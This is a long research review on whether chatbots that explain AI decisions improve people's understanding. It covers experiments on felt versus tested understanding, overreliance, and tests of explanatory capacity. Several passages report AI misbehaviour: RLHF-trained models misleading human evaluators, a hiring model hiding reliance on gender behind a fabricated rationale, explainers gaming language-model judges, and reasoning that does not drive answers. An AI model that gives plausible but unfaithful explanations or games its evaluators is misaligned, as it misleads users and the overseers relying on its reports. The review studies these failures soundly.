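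As a share of the maximum rating, satisfaction is 0.92 for the short explanation and 0.76 for the counting one. The counting explanation scores higher overall as long as *w* is below about 0.69. In practice, satisfaction could easily get more weight than that, because clicking on a rating is quicker and easier than answering a test question.

The question used to judge an explanation matters too. A third explanation might say only, "Your chance of having the disease is about 1 in 12." Patients who read it would do very well if the chatbot asked them for that number, but badly if it asked about a different medical test. This is why Macina and colleagues' method uses a new problem.

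Experiments suggest that training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give responses that people are likely to approve of. The training raised approval, but not necessarily correctness. When people evaluated the model's programs, their error rate rose from 31.3% before the training to 45.7% after it. Some also became more confident in their wrong judgements. In a further experiment, a model trained on a more accurate reward gave more correct answers and misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models are now old, so the size of the effect may be different today.

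Training on preferences can also make a model's explanations of its own output less faithful, as Ferreira, Aziz and Titov showed in *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025). The reward model, which stands in for human judges during training, scores both the answer and the reasons given for it. Suppose a hiring model gives an answer that scores well but bases it on an applicant's gender. An explanation that mentions this will lose marks for bias, so the hiring model can get the highest score by giving the same answer and citing her experience instead.

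One remedy is to give the reward model a causal attribution, an estimate of which parts of the input produced the answer, so that it can compare this with the explanation. In controlled settings, this made misleading explanations less common. However, the method depends on the accuracy of the attribution. If the attribution fails to detect the influence of gender, for example, a false explanation that leaves gender out keeps its high score.

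A more direct check is to rerun the model on an altered prompt, as Karvonen and colleagues did to produce their training examples. Each investigation costs roughly one or two dollars with a strong investigating model and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one, so the check is affordable for training.

For understanding, the corresponding remedy is a delayed test. In the Turkish field experiment on mathematics practice, an ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores but lowered their results in a later exam without AI. A reward based on practice scores would have favoured giving students the chatbot, while one based on the exam would have favoured letting them work alone. By the time of a delayed test, however, the listener has also learned from other sources. A developer can deal with this by assigning explanations at random and comparing groups, but cannot update the chatbot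 after every conversation. Macina and colleagues' student takes its test straight after the lesson and has no memory that could fade, so the experiment does not show how long a person would remember what the tutor taught.

A comprehension test that asks only what an explanation said can also reward a false explanation of a system's output. An applicant who is told that her income caused a refusal will pass such a test even if the bank's model relied on her postcode. The test should instead measure simulatability, by asking her to predict the model's decisions on other applications. A false explanation then lowers her score whenever it leads to a wrong prediction.

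The explainer should have no control over how its explanations are marked. A theorem prover meets this condition because a persuasive explanation can't change its rules, although the translation into logic remains a weak point. A language model judge is easier to exploit, since an explainer that trains against it for long enough may find arguments it wrongly accepts. Kirchner and colleagues addressed this by retraining the verifier on the sneaky prover's successes. Macina and colleagues used one model as the judge during training and another for the final evaluation, so the tutor could not have adapted to the second judge's weaknesses unless the first judge shared them.

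## Whether people understand more when they can ask

A simulated student can show that a tutor's explanations work on a language model, but finding out whether people learn more from an explanation they can question takes experiments on people. Those experiments have had conflicting results, partly because researchers have measured different things.

### What researchers measure

Suppose a loan officer has spent an hour discussing a bank's credit model with a chatbot. A researcher could look for four kinds of benefit:

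- Felt understanding. The researcher asks her how well she understands the model, usually on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7.
- Tested understanding. She predicts what the model will decide about new applications, or answers questions about how it works.
- Decision accuracy. The researcher counts how many of her own final decisions are correct.
- Reliance. The researcher checks whether she accepts the model's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance.

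Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another. If the officer knows that the model rejects almost everyone under 25, she can predict its decisions well, but her own decisions will be poor if she copies it. She could also make good decisions from long lending experience without understanding the model at all. Felt understanding is the easiest to measure but the least reliable, because people are bad at judging how well they understand a mechanism.

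The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this with everyday objects. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they taught people to use a seven-point scale of understanding and had them rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that depended on knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

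People may confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker, and wants instructions rather than an account of radio waves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system. A loan officer with a good chatbot could make both mistakes, and think she understands the credit model because she knows how to get answers about it and they are always available.

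According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. That research concerns explanations of a subject, but explanations of an AI system's output could have the same effect. If researchers only ask people whether a conversation helped, they therefore cannot tell whether those people understand more or just think they do.

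### Evidence that conversation helps

*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) tested 120 students and staff at a university in Singapore. Participants saw explanations that marked the parts of a picture that mattered most to an image classifier's prediction. Grad-CAM marks them with a coloured heatmap, and LIME outlines regions of the picture. Half the participants then discussed an example with a human expert they believed was an AI system. The others reread the page for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation.

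Everyone took the same test before and after. For each of five pictures, three classifiers gave the same label, and participants had to use the explanations to pick the classifier that would be most accurate on other pictures. For a picture of a Siamese cat, the best choice was a classifier that relied on the cat's head and body and ignored the background.

| Explanation and group | Correct before | Correct after | Felt understanding before (1–7) | Felt understanding after (1–7) |
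|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| LIME, rereading | 37% | 40% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM, rereading | 81% | 79% | 4.1 | 4.4 |

The conversations improved both measures, while rereading did little for either. With conversation, test scores rose by between half and three quarters of a question out of five. People who saw heatmaps did well from the start but felt they understood them only moderately, so people can underestimate their understanding as well as overestimate it.

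The transcripts show why rereading was no substitute for asking questions. Several participants took the heatmap literally and thought the classifier measured the animals' temperature. Some asked why lifeless objects were warmer than their surroundings. Others thought the explanation method was the classifier. The experts running the study had often failed to anticipate such questions, and rereading a page that doesn't explain what a heatmap is will not correct someone who misreads it. Only 16 of the 397 questions were about how to read the diagrams. Many more were about machine learning in general or how the explanation methods work, so much of the conversation covered background rather than the classifier's output.

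Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, replaced the human expert with a model called EMCEE. They started from LLaVA-1.5, an open model that can discuss images, and trained it on conversations it had generated itself, after a filter had removed answers that it judged to be false. Sixty people either talked to EMCEE, talked to the original LLaVA-1.5 or reread the page. Averaged over four explanation methods, the results were:

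| Group | Correct before | Correct after | Change in felt understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMCEE | 46% | 67% | +1.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46% | 54% | +0.8 |
| Rereading | 45% | 47% | −0.05 |

Each group had only five people per explanation method, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any result for a single method. A chatbot that is often wrong can evidently leave people feeling much better informed. People's sense of understanding rose about three fifths as much with LLaVA-1.5 as with EMCEE, but their test scores rose less than two fifths as much. Three people checked a sample of answers and rated 23% to 30% of LLaVA-1.5's factually incorrect, depending on the type of question, compared with 13% to 20% of EMCEE's.

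In both experiments, the people who could ask questions also received more information than those who could not. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, removed this advantage by making the same explanations available to both groups. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) Participants learned about a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One group received a report containing all the explanations. The other group could see each explanation, in a chat window, only by clicking on a preset question, such as which attributes had the biggest impact.

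Participants first guessed people's incomes from intuition. They then studied the model's predictions with the explanations, and finally predicted what the model would predict for the people from the first stage. The groups started at a similar level, but those who chose their questions did significantly better in the final test than those who read the report (p = 0.004). The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of the first group would beat a randomly chosen member of the second about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood or how confident they were, so choosing questions seems to have helped people learn without making them feel better informed.

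The main weakness of this experiment is that the researchers recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They removed people who finished too quickly or failed attention checks. They also removed anyone who justified a final prediction by citing "Work Life Balance", a random attribute they had added that had no influence on the model. People may have cited it because they were not paying attention, but also because they had not understood the model, so this rule may have removed some of the people who learned least. The two groups were left with 53 and 54 people, so there is no obvious sign that the rule affected one much more than the other.

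### Evidence that it mainly raises confidence

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from an experiment in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 306 people judged ten loan applications. Participants made a decision alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. The advice was right for seven applications and wrong for three.

One group received only the advice. The other four could also consult the same five explanation methods, through a dashboard or one of three chatbots. The simplest chatbot offered questions as buttons. The second also compared the explanations with the reasons the participant had given for the first decision. The third used GPT-4 and let people type whatever they liked.

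To measure reliance, the researchers looked at cases where the participant's first decision conflicted with the advice:

| Source of explanations | Switched to right advice | Held out against wrong advice | All final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chatbot with buttons | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chatbot that discussed the user's reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% |
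| GPT-4 chatbot | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All four ways of presenting explanations made people significantly less likely to reject wrong advice, and this effect was significantly worse with GPT-4 than with the dashboard. Only the chatbot with buttons made people significantly more likely to switch to right advice. The differences in overall accuracy were small and not statistically significant, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden the increase in overreliance. Accepting all the advice without reading an explanation would have given 70% accuracy, which no group reached.

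A simple example shows how accuracy can hide a change in reliance. Suppose the loan officer disagrees with the model about 40 applications, and the model is right about 20 of them. Talking to a chatbot raises the share of advice she accepts from 40% to 80%, whether the advice is right or wrong:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 20 of 40 |
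| After | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 20 of 40 |

Her accuracy is the same, but she now accepts 16 pieces of wrong advice instead of 8. In general, if the model is right in *R* of the disagreements and wrong in *W*, and acceptance of both kinds of advice rises by the same share *d*, the number of correct decisions changes by

*d*(*R* − *W*)

If the model had been right about 30 of the 40 applications, this change would have raised her score from 18 to 26, even though she would have been no better at telling good advice from bad. An experiment with a mostly accurate AI system can therefore make any persuasive explanation look useful. If the model later got worse and was right about only 10 of the 40, the same change would lower her score from 22 to 14.

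He and colleagues' statistical tests do not support their abstract's claim that conversation led to better understanding than the dashboard. The dashboard and the two scripted chatbots did not differ significantly in felt understanding. The researchers also tested understanding by asking participants which three features had most influenced their decision and comparing the answers with SHAP's ranking of what mattered to the model. GPT-4 users did significantly worse on this test than people with the dashboard or the other chatbots. They also spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group.

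This test of understanding is flawed because someone who adopts the model's reasons uncritically will score well. Participants who scored higher did tend to make more accurate decisions (a correlation of 0.33), while their own ratings of how well they understood the features had almost no relation to accuracy (0.05). But participants who scored higher on either measure also tended to resist wrong advice less often, so knowing what a model relies on doesn't show people when it is mistaken.

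The GPT-4 result also needs some caution. He and colleagues added that group later, outside their preregistered plan, so its members may have differed from the others in ways that random assignment would have evened out. They attribute the overreliance to the illusion of explanatory depth. This is plausible, but the experiment does not show that the illusion was the cause, because they did not ask participants to explain the model and then rate their understanding again, as Rozenblit and Keil did.

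In Hong and Roth's January study, too, explanations raised people's confidence far more than their ability to predict the model. Conversation may add to the problem by letting a system use the listener's own words. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) imagine a travel assistant that recommends a destination and reminds the user that he wanted outdoor activities and is travelling with a child. The explanation fits him well, but he can't tell whether those preferences shaped the recommendation or the assistant retrieved them afterwards to justify it. The paper uses the example to argue for studying explanation as dialogue, and reports no experiment.

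Ratings cannot settle the dispute, since they would rise in either case. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 63 surgeons and physicians in which explanations in formats designed for clinicians scored higher than raw SHAP charts for trust, acceptance and usability. In another study, 30 healthcare professionals said that conversation gave them a clearer understanding of a diabetes model. Neither result shows whether the clinicians would have noticed a wrong prediction.

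### Why the results differ

How much asking questions helps depends largely on the alternative. The Singapore participants who could not ask questions could only reread a page that had already confused some of them. A better page might have answered many of their questions. In May, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with a page of questions and answers in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* They based the page on the topics the chatbot was designed to cover and on common questions from an earlier trial.

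Their 42 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. They had help from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data, so that it made noticeable mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Both groups saw graphs of how each input affected the model's predictions. After 16 practice cases with feedback, participants lost access to the chatbot or the page, made predictions for new cases and answered questions about the model:

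| Measure | Chatbot | Question-and-answer page |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about how the model behaves | 50% correct | 47% correct |
| Questions about where it makes large errors | 34% correct | 31% correct |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Both groups predicted rentals better than the model, whose average error was 120.6. Kruschel and colleagues call the results preliminary but do not expect a much larger sample to change them substantially. That is too confident, because with so few participants, the chatbot could have a real advantage of ten percentage points on the questions about the model's behaviour despite these results. The experiment does show that a chatbot may not have the same advantage over a good page as over a poor one.

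The quality of the alternative also helps explain why Mindlin and colleagues and He and colleagues got different results. In the income experiment, people who chose their questions did better than people who received every answer at once. In the loan experiment, the dashboard users could already choose which explanation to see, and a chatbot did not significantly improve their understanding. Choosing what to look at may therefore help more than conversation itself. A chatbot would still have an advantage when the user has a problem that the designers of a menu didn't anticipate, such as believing that a heatmap measures heat.

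People have to ask useful questions to get that advantage. The participants who talked to a human expert asked between six and seven questions each about a single example. GPT-4 users in the loan experiment sent about three messages per application, and about 40% of their messages were based on questions the system had suggested. Others were greetings or requests for the chatbot's opinion, such as whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. An opinion gives users more advice to follow but doesn't help them check the advice they already have. Kruschel and colleagues suspect their participants used the chatbot too little for it to make a difference.

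The order of questions may also matter. Mindlin and colleagues compared the 15 people who improved most with 15 who improved least or not at all. Those who improved most asked more questions, and typically found out which attributes were important before asking what would happen if one of them changed. The others more often asked about individual changes straight away. This doesn't prove that the first approach works better, because attentive people may both ask more and learn more. Designers could test whether it does, for example by suggesting an overview question first. They could also require a minimum number of questions, as in the Explanation Navigator experiment.

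The result can also depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues chose pictures for which the most accurate classifier also had the most sensible explanation, so trusting a sensible explanation led to the right answer. They acknowledge that they did not investigate whether people's increased trust was misplaced. In the income experiment, people had to predict the model's output, whether or not it was right, so the experiment could not measure overreliance. In the loan experiment, people had to recognise when the model was wrong, and explanations of its reasons did little to help them. A conversation could well make someone better at predicting a model but also more likely to accept its mistakes.

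In some tests, including those of SimXAI and TalkToModel, people can use the system while they answer. These tests measure how easily people can get information, which is what a loan officer needs if the chatbot will always be available. Kruschel and colleagues removed the help before the test to measure what people had retained. Their planned full study will add a group with no assistance and a model whose workings are hidden, because participants may have learned from the feedback on their practice predictions or the graphs rather than from either kind of help.

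*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) identifies five patterns of chatbot use that correspond to measured overreliance, a first step that may eventually let researchers detect it during a conversation. A chatbot that recognised such a pattern could ask the loan officer to predict the model's next decision before showing it to her. A wrong prediction would reveal a gap in her understanding that she might not have noticed and give her a specific question to ask.

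## Answering the latest prompt and being able to explain

A loan applicant could learn something useful from a system that can give only one good answer. Two chatbots might both tell her that her income was too low, one because it consulted the credit model and the other because refusals usually mention income. She can't tell from their first answers which one can explain the decision and which is only responding to the prompt, but the right follow-up questions may reveal the difference.

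### Four tests

Philosophers distinguish between knowing why something happened and understanding why. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who hears that faulty wiring caused a fire. She knows why the fire started, but she can't explain how faulty wiring starts one. Wei expresses the difference in logical notation. If *t* : *p* means that *t* explains *p*, and K means that someone knows what follows, then

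knowing why *p*: K(*t* : *p*), for some *t*

understanding why *p*: K(*t*₂ : (*t*₁ : *p*)), for some *t*₁ and *t*₂

The extra explanation, *t*₂, shows why *t*₁ explains *p*. A listener who types "Why?" a second time often wants this, and MYCIN couldn't provide it because it had rules but not the medical reasons behind them. Wei treats understanding as a matter of degree, from a minimal grasp to an ideal that serves only as a limit. Explanatory capacity also comes in degrees, and four tests can show how far a system's extends.

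The what-if test is based on the philosopher James Woodward's argument that an explanation should let people work out what would have happened if things had been different. Any chatbot can write "Your income was too low." To pass the test, it must also say correctly whether an income of £40,000 would have been enough, which requires information about how the decision depends on income. The bank can check the answer by running its model again with that income.

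The agreement test requires each elaboration to fit the earlier ones or openly correct them, because the applicant will combine the answers she gets. Vague answers can pass this test too easily. In Wei's example, someone thinks lightning, arson, a campfire or a power line might have caused a forest fire. An explanation that combines all four possibilities is safe but doesn't identify the cause, so it gets a lower grade in Wei's logic. Similarly, a chatbot that says "income, debts or credit history may have played a part" will rarely contradict itself, but it will fail the what-if test.

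A system passes the action test if the knowledge in its explanation also guides what it does. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) draws a similar requirement from the philosophical idea of the basing relation, under which people know something only if they believe it because of their evidence. A student who ignores the teacher's sound explanation and gives the right answer anyway doesn't know the answer. Likewise, a sound account of credit risk doesn't explain a bank model's refusal if something else caused the refusal.

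A system passes the limits test if it recognises the limits of its explanation. Chacón Sartori points out that a skilled doctor who can diagnose a disease but not treat it knows this and refers the patient to someone else. A chatbot that can't recognise its limits will answer every question with the same confidence, so the applicant can't tell which answers have any basis.

The table applies the tests to five systems that explain an output:

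| System | What if? | Agreement | Action | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page of prepared answers | Only cases the writer foresaw | Depends on the writer | No link to the decision | Can't invent an answer, but doesn't point out what is missing |
| Rule trace (MYCIN) | Only by running the program again | Yes, all answers come from the same rules | Yes | Can show that a fact came from the user, but not that a rule lacks a reason |
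| 1989 planner (PEA) | Only by running the program again | Yes, answers share one knowledge base | Yes | Draws only on its knowledge base, but can't detect mistakes in it |
| Language model with explanation tools (SimXAI) | Yes, if it chooses the right function and values | Usually, but explanation methods can conflict | Yes, when it uses the tools | May fill a gap with general knowledge |
| Language model alone | Answers anything, but often wrongly about itself | Nothing guarantees it | Uncertain | Unreliable |

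MYCIN and PEA do well on the action test because their explanations and advice come from the same knowledge. However, they can answer only a few kinds of question, and explanatory capacity requires being able to answer an open range of questions. SimXAI handles more questions, but if its language model answers without calling a function, the applicant gets a reactive explanation that looks like all the others.

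A language model alone may do better when it explains a subject such as nursing, because it can draw on a great deal of writing about that subject.

### A lookup table with every answer

Suppose the bank has a table of every conversation an applicant could have, each paired with a good reply to her latest message. The software looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Its what-if answers are correct, its replies are consistent with one another, and they include "I don't know" whenever a good explainer would say so. The software therefore passes three of the four tests without doing any reasoning.

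The table fails the action test. If the bank updates its credit model to give debts more weight than income, the table will keep giving the old explanations until someone rewrites every affected entry. Even if the bank also stored the decisions in the table, changing a decision would not change its explanation. In a system with explanatory capacity, one change to how income counts would alter many decisions and their explanations together.

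The philosopher Ned Block described a similar machine, known as "Blockhead", in 1981. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates how much storage it would need. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words. Storing a 100-word reply to each would take about 10⁴⁰³ bits, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

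Choi uses such cases to distinguish memorising from knowing. A system memorises if its description has to grow as it gives more answers, and knows if its description stays the same size while the number of independent answers it can give grows without limit. For example, a multiplication table needs new entries for larger numbers, but long multiplication works for numbers of any size. A finite system that can correctly answer an unlimited variety of questions therefore can't be a lookup table.

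This reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot with a short menu. If an applicant can choose from 20 questions at each of four turns, there are only 168,420 sequences of one to four questions, and a 100-word reply to each would fit in less than 30 megabytes. So a tester who wants to rule out stored replies should ask questions the designers could not have listed in advance.

Even a system that isn't a lookup table may give explanations that are unrelated to the decisions they are meant to explain. A language model could learn how loan officers generally justify refusals and apply those patterns to applicants it has never encountered, but its explanations might still have no connection to the bank's credit model. Conversation alone can't establish that connection, so a tester also has to change the credit model or the application and check whether the explanations still match the decisions.

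### When actions and explanations come apart

Chacón Sartori compared language models' explanations with the success of their actions in two technical tasks, using Claude Opus 4.5 and checking the results with GPT-5.2. At each step, the model read measurements, proposed a cause for the current problem, chose a change from a fixed list and saw the result.

In the first task, compiler optimisation, the language model had 12 options for changing how a compiler translated ten small programs into machine instructions, and it tried to make the programs run faster. The measurements, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its fast cache memory, gave only indirect evidence of what was happening inside the chip. In the other task, hyperparameter tuning, the model adjusted the settings used to train a small image classifier. The language model had 24 options and could see directly whether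 training was going well.

An action counted as successful if it improved performance. An explanation counted as correct if the measurement it named changed as predicted.

| Task | Successful actions | Correct explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler optimisation | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

In one compiler test, the model tried to speed up a program by reducing cache misses. The program became up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses barely changed, so something else must have caused the speedup. In the tuning task, the model correctly identified that a new training method had made training unstable. It then tried a common remedy, limiting the size of each adjustment, but the classifier's error score rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

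The difference between the two tasks was 61 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 91, so the existence of a reversal is more certain than its size. Chacón Sartori estimates that individual scores could be off by 10 to 15 points, partly because a measurement can change by chance. The tasks also differed in ways other than how much the model could observe, such as the number of options and the amount of established advice available, so the experiment can't show what caused the reversal. With only two tasks, it also can't show how common such reversals are.

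Another result makes the compiler figure harder to trust. When Chacón Sartori varied how much of its earlier work the model could see, the average rate of successful actions peaked at 33% and fell to 20% with the longest history. Both rates are far below the main result of 72%, and Chacón Sartori does not explain the discrepancy.

Chacón Sartori concludes that the models' actions were not properly based on their explanations, but the experiment did not test this directly. In the tuning example, the diagnosis may well have led the model to choose its remedy, even though the remedy failed. In the compiler task, the overall rates don't show how often a correct explanation accompanied a successful action. With rates of 72% and 41%, the two could have occurred together in anywhere from 13% to 41% of steps. A better test would be to change the model's explanation before it chose an action and see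 whether its choice changed.

Researchers have also tested whether the reasoning that models write before answering affects their answers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a 2025 study of leading open models found that 30% to 60% of their reasoning steps had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory found that a model did no worse on a formal reasoning task when researchers replaced its correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text. Some written reasoning evidently has little effect on the answer, though the first study implies that many steps do matter.

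### Correct definitions, wrong applications

A model can also explain a concept correctly and then fail to use it. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly described an ABAB rhyme scheme, produced words that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When using concepts they had defined correctly, they misjudged about 28% of examples and failed about 40% of tasks that involved writing or editing examples.

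The paper reports a 55% error rate for judging examples, which is double the actual rate, scaled so that random guessing would score 100%. The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects to the doubling and halves all three error rates. But the paper's note on the results mentions doubling only for judging examples, so the other two error rates, both 40%, should not be halved.

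Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku. A model that can define a haiku may still make mistakes that no exam designer expected, which the researchers call "potemkin understanding". They claim that no human would give GPT-4o's combination of right and wrong answers about rhyme.

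The blog post replies that students often memorise definitions they can't use, and that the study had no human participants for comparison. These are good objections to the claim that the pattern is unique to machines, but a nursing student still can't assume that a chatbot that can define a pressure sore will also recognise one from a description.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models, in a separate query, whether examples they had produced fit the concept. GPT-4o's judgement conflicted with what it had set out to produce about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. But when models graded their own answers to new questions, o3-mini's error rate was about 33%, slightly worse than average, so a model that does well on one test of agreement with itself can do poorly on another.

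These models are now old, but later work has found similar problems:

- *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reports that models could state the procedure for comparing decimals but did not carry it out reliably.
- In *MalruleLib* (2026), models solved 65.7% of mathematics problems but predicted the answer a student with a particular misconception would give only 40.5% of the time, or 46.5% with worked steps. They had difficulty even when the prompt stated the misconception. Training models to correct mistakes may make it harder for them to imitate one.
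- *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B a procedure for checking whether every number in a list was positive. The instructions helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones.
- In *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean-language test, eight models received the knowledge they needed. They still scored between 62.7% and 94.3% on the questions that were hardest to apply it to. Telling them how to apply the knowledge raised their scores by 2.9 to 15.3 points.

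The best score in *KLEAR* suggests that some models have little trouble applying the knowledge they receive. Researchers interviewed by Quanta Magazine acknowledged that the newest systems may not share the failures of small open models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributed the failures in an earlier Apple study to a training quirk that he said GPT-5.5 and later models do not have. He was describing his own company's models, however, and said it would be interesting to revisit the study.

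Models can also encode knowledge that they can't explain. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared the grammatical knowledge reflected in the probabilities models give to text with their answers to questions about grammar. For the best-resourced languages, the probabilities were 47 percentage points more accurate than the answers in the smallest Gemma 3 model, but only 7 points more accurate in the largest. Chacón Sartori describes language models as the opposite of a master craftsman, who works well but can't explain how, though the smallest Gemma model resembles the craftsman on grammar.

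### A plausible reason for a recommendation

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, want AI systems to concentrate on explanations that make sense to users, an approach they call "Explanatory AI". In their main example, a hospital system recommends reducing a patient's medication. A conventional explanation might give SHAP scores of +0.15 for her kidney tests, +0.12 for her age and −0.08 for her recent blood pressure. Explanatory AI would instead explain that her blood pressure has been consistently good for a month and her kidney function has declined, so a lower dose would be gentler on her kidneys.

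The second explanation is much easier to understand, but it doesn't match the scores. Under the usual reading of SHAP, a positive score supports the recommendation and a negative one counts against it. The second explanation omits age, which had the second-largest effect, and presents blood pressure as a reason for a lower dose when it counted against one. The scores are only illustrative, but the example shows how a sensible clinical reason can replace the one that influenced the system. Meske and colleagues acknowledge the danger of false explanations and call for ways to validate them, but don't provide one.

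A doctor could apply the what-if test by asking what dose the system would recommend if the kidney tests were normal. If declining kidney function led to the reduction, as the system explained, the system should be less likely to reduce the dose when the results are normal. Running the system on the same record with normal kidney results would show whether that is true.

Meske and colleagues based their case partly on six observation and interview sessions with nursing staff at several German facilities in July 2024. Staff wanted short steps, plain language, videos, translations and help with wording their records. They preferred instructions that sounded like advice from a colleague, and nobody asked how a model worked.

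These findings are useful for designing instructions, but they provide little evidence about explaining a system's recommendations. The project aimed to guide carers with little training, and the researchers did not test a working system. Staff also mentioned using records as justification or evidence when someone complained. A plausible reason that played no part in the decision could then mislead an investigation. Some staff felt more confident after a short, confident explanation even if they didn't fully understand the system, which could encourage overreliance.

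Meske and colleagues reply that conventional methods answer "How did the algorithm decide?", while Explanatory AI answers "Why does this make sense?" They suggest that organisations may need both. This reply is convincing when a nurse asks why stroke patients need turning, but less so for the medication example, because "I recommend this because..." sounds like an answer to both questions. The system could avoid the confusion by first reporting that kidney tests and age had the most influence, then separately giving the clinical case for a lower dose.

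### People misstate their reasons too

The strongest objection to the four tests is that they may demand more from AI systems than from people:

1. People can't report the neural processes behind their decisions.
2. They often misstate their reasons as well.
3. They still count as able to explain what they do.
4. AI systems should have to meet the same standard as people.
5. A sensible account of a system's reasons should therefore be enough, whether or not it matches the underlying computation.

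*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) offers some support for this view. It compares models' reasoning with people's quick, automatic thinking, and calls it odd to expect models to solve problems that most people could not reason through without mistakes.

People can't describe what their neurons are doing, and none of the tests requires an AI system to describe the equivalent. The applicant wants to know whether a higher income would have changed the decision, not which numbers the model multiplied together. An explanation can answer that question correctly in terms of income and debts.

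The evidence that people misstate their reasons is also strong. In a 1977 paper that Chacón Sartori summarises, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that people gave plausible reasons for preferring one item over another, but those reasons did not reflect how they had chosen. They could show this only by comparing people's stated reasons with evidence about what had influenced them, the same comparison that Karvonen and colleagues made by editing Gemma's prompts.

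Someone other than the decision-maker may give a better explanation. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) makes this claim about tutoring. It compares guidance from expert interviews with guidance that GPT-4o extracted from conversations that included replies by novice and expert tutors. If the claim is correct, an explainer doesn't need to introspect, and a bank can use one system to explain another. The bank still needs evidence that the explanation matches what the deciding system does.

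People count as able to explain themselves partly because listeners have more evidence than a single plausible answer. If a loan officer says she refused an application because of low income, she should treat similar applicants the same way, and her colleagues can challenge her if she doesn't. Listeners also have long experience of how people misunderstand things, but much less of how language models do, so the same answer can deserve less trust when it comes from a model.

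Even if people and AI systems are held to the same standard, a plausible explanation is not enough. An explanation can leave out the neural or computational details, but the reasons it gives must match how the decision was made.

The what-if test doesn't need to change in response to the objection, because a listener can apply it to a person or a machine without looking inside either. The agreement test still works if it allows an explainer to correct a mistake openly, as people sometimes do on reflection.

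The action test needs to be less strict. It shouldn't require the explanation to describe every step of the computation, or require the same component to make the decision and explain it. But if the bank changes how its model treats income, the explanations should change too.

The limits test should also allow for degrees, because people often overestimate their own understanding, as Rozenblit and Keil found with zips and can openers. It would be unfair to expect an AI system to recognise every gap in its knowledge, but reasonable to expect a bank's chatbot to tell an applicant when it has answered without consulting the credit model.
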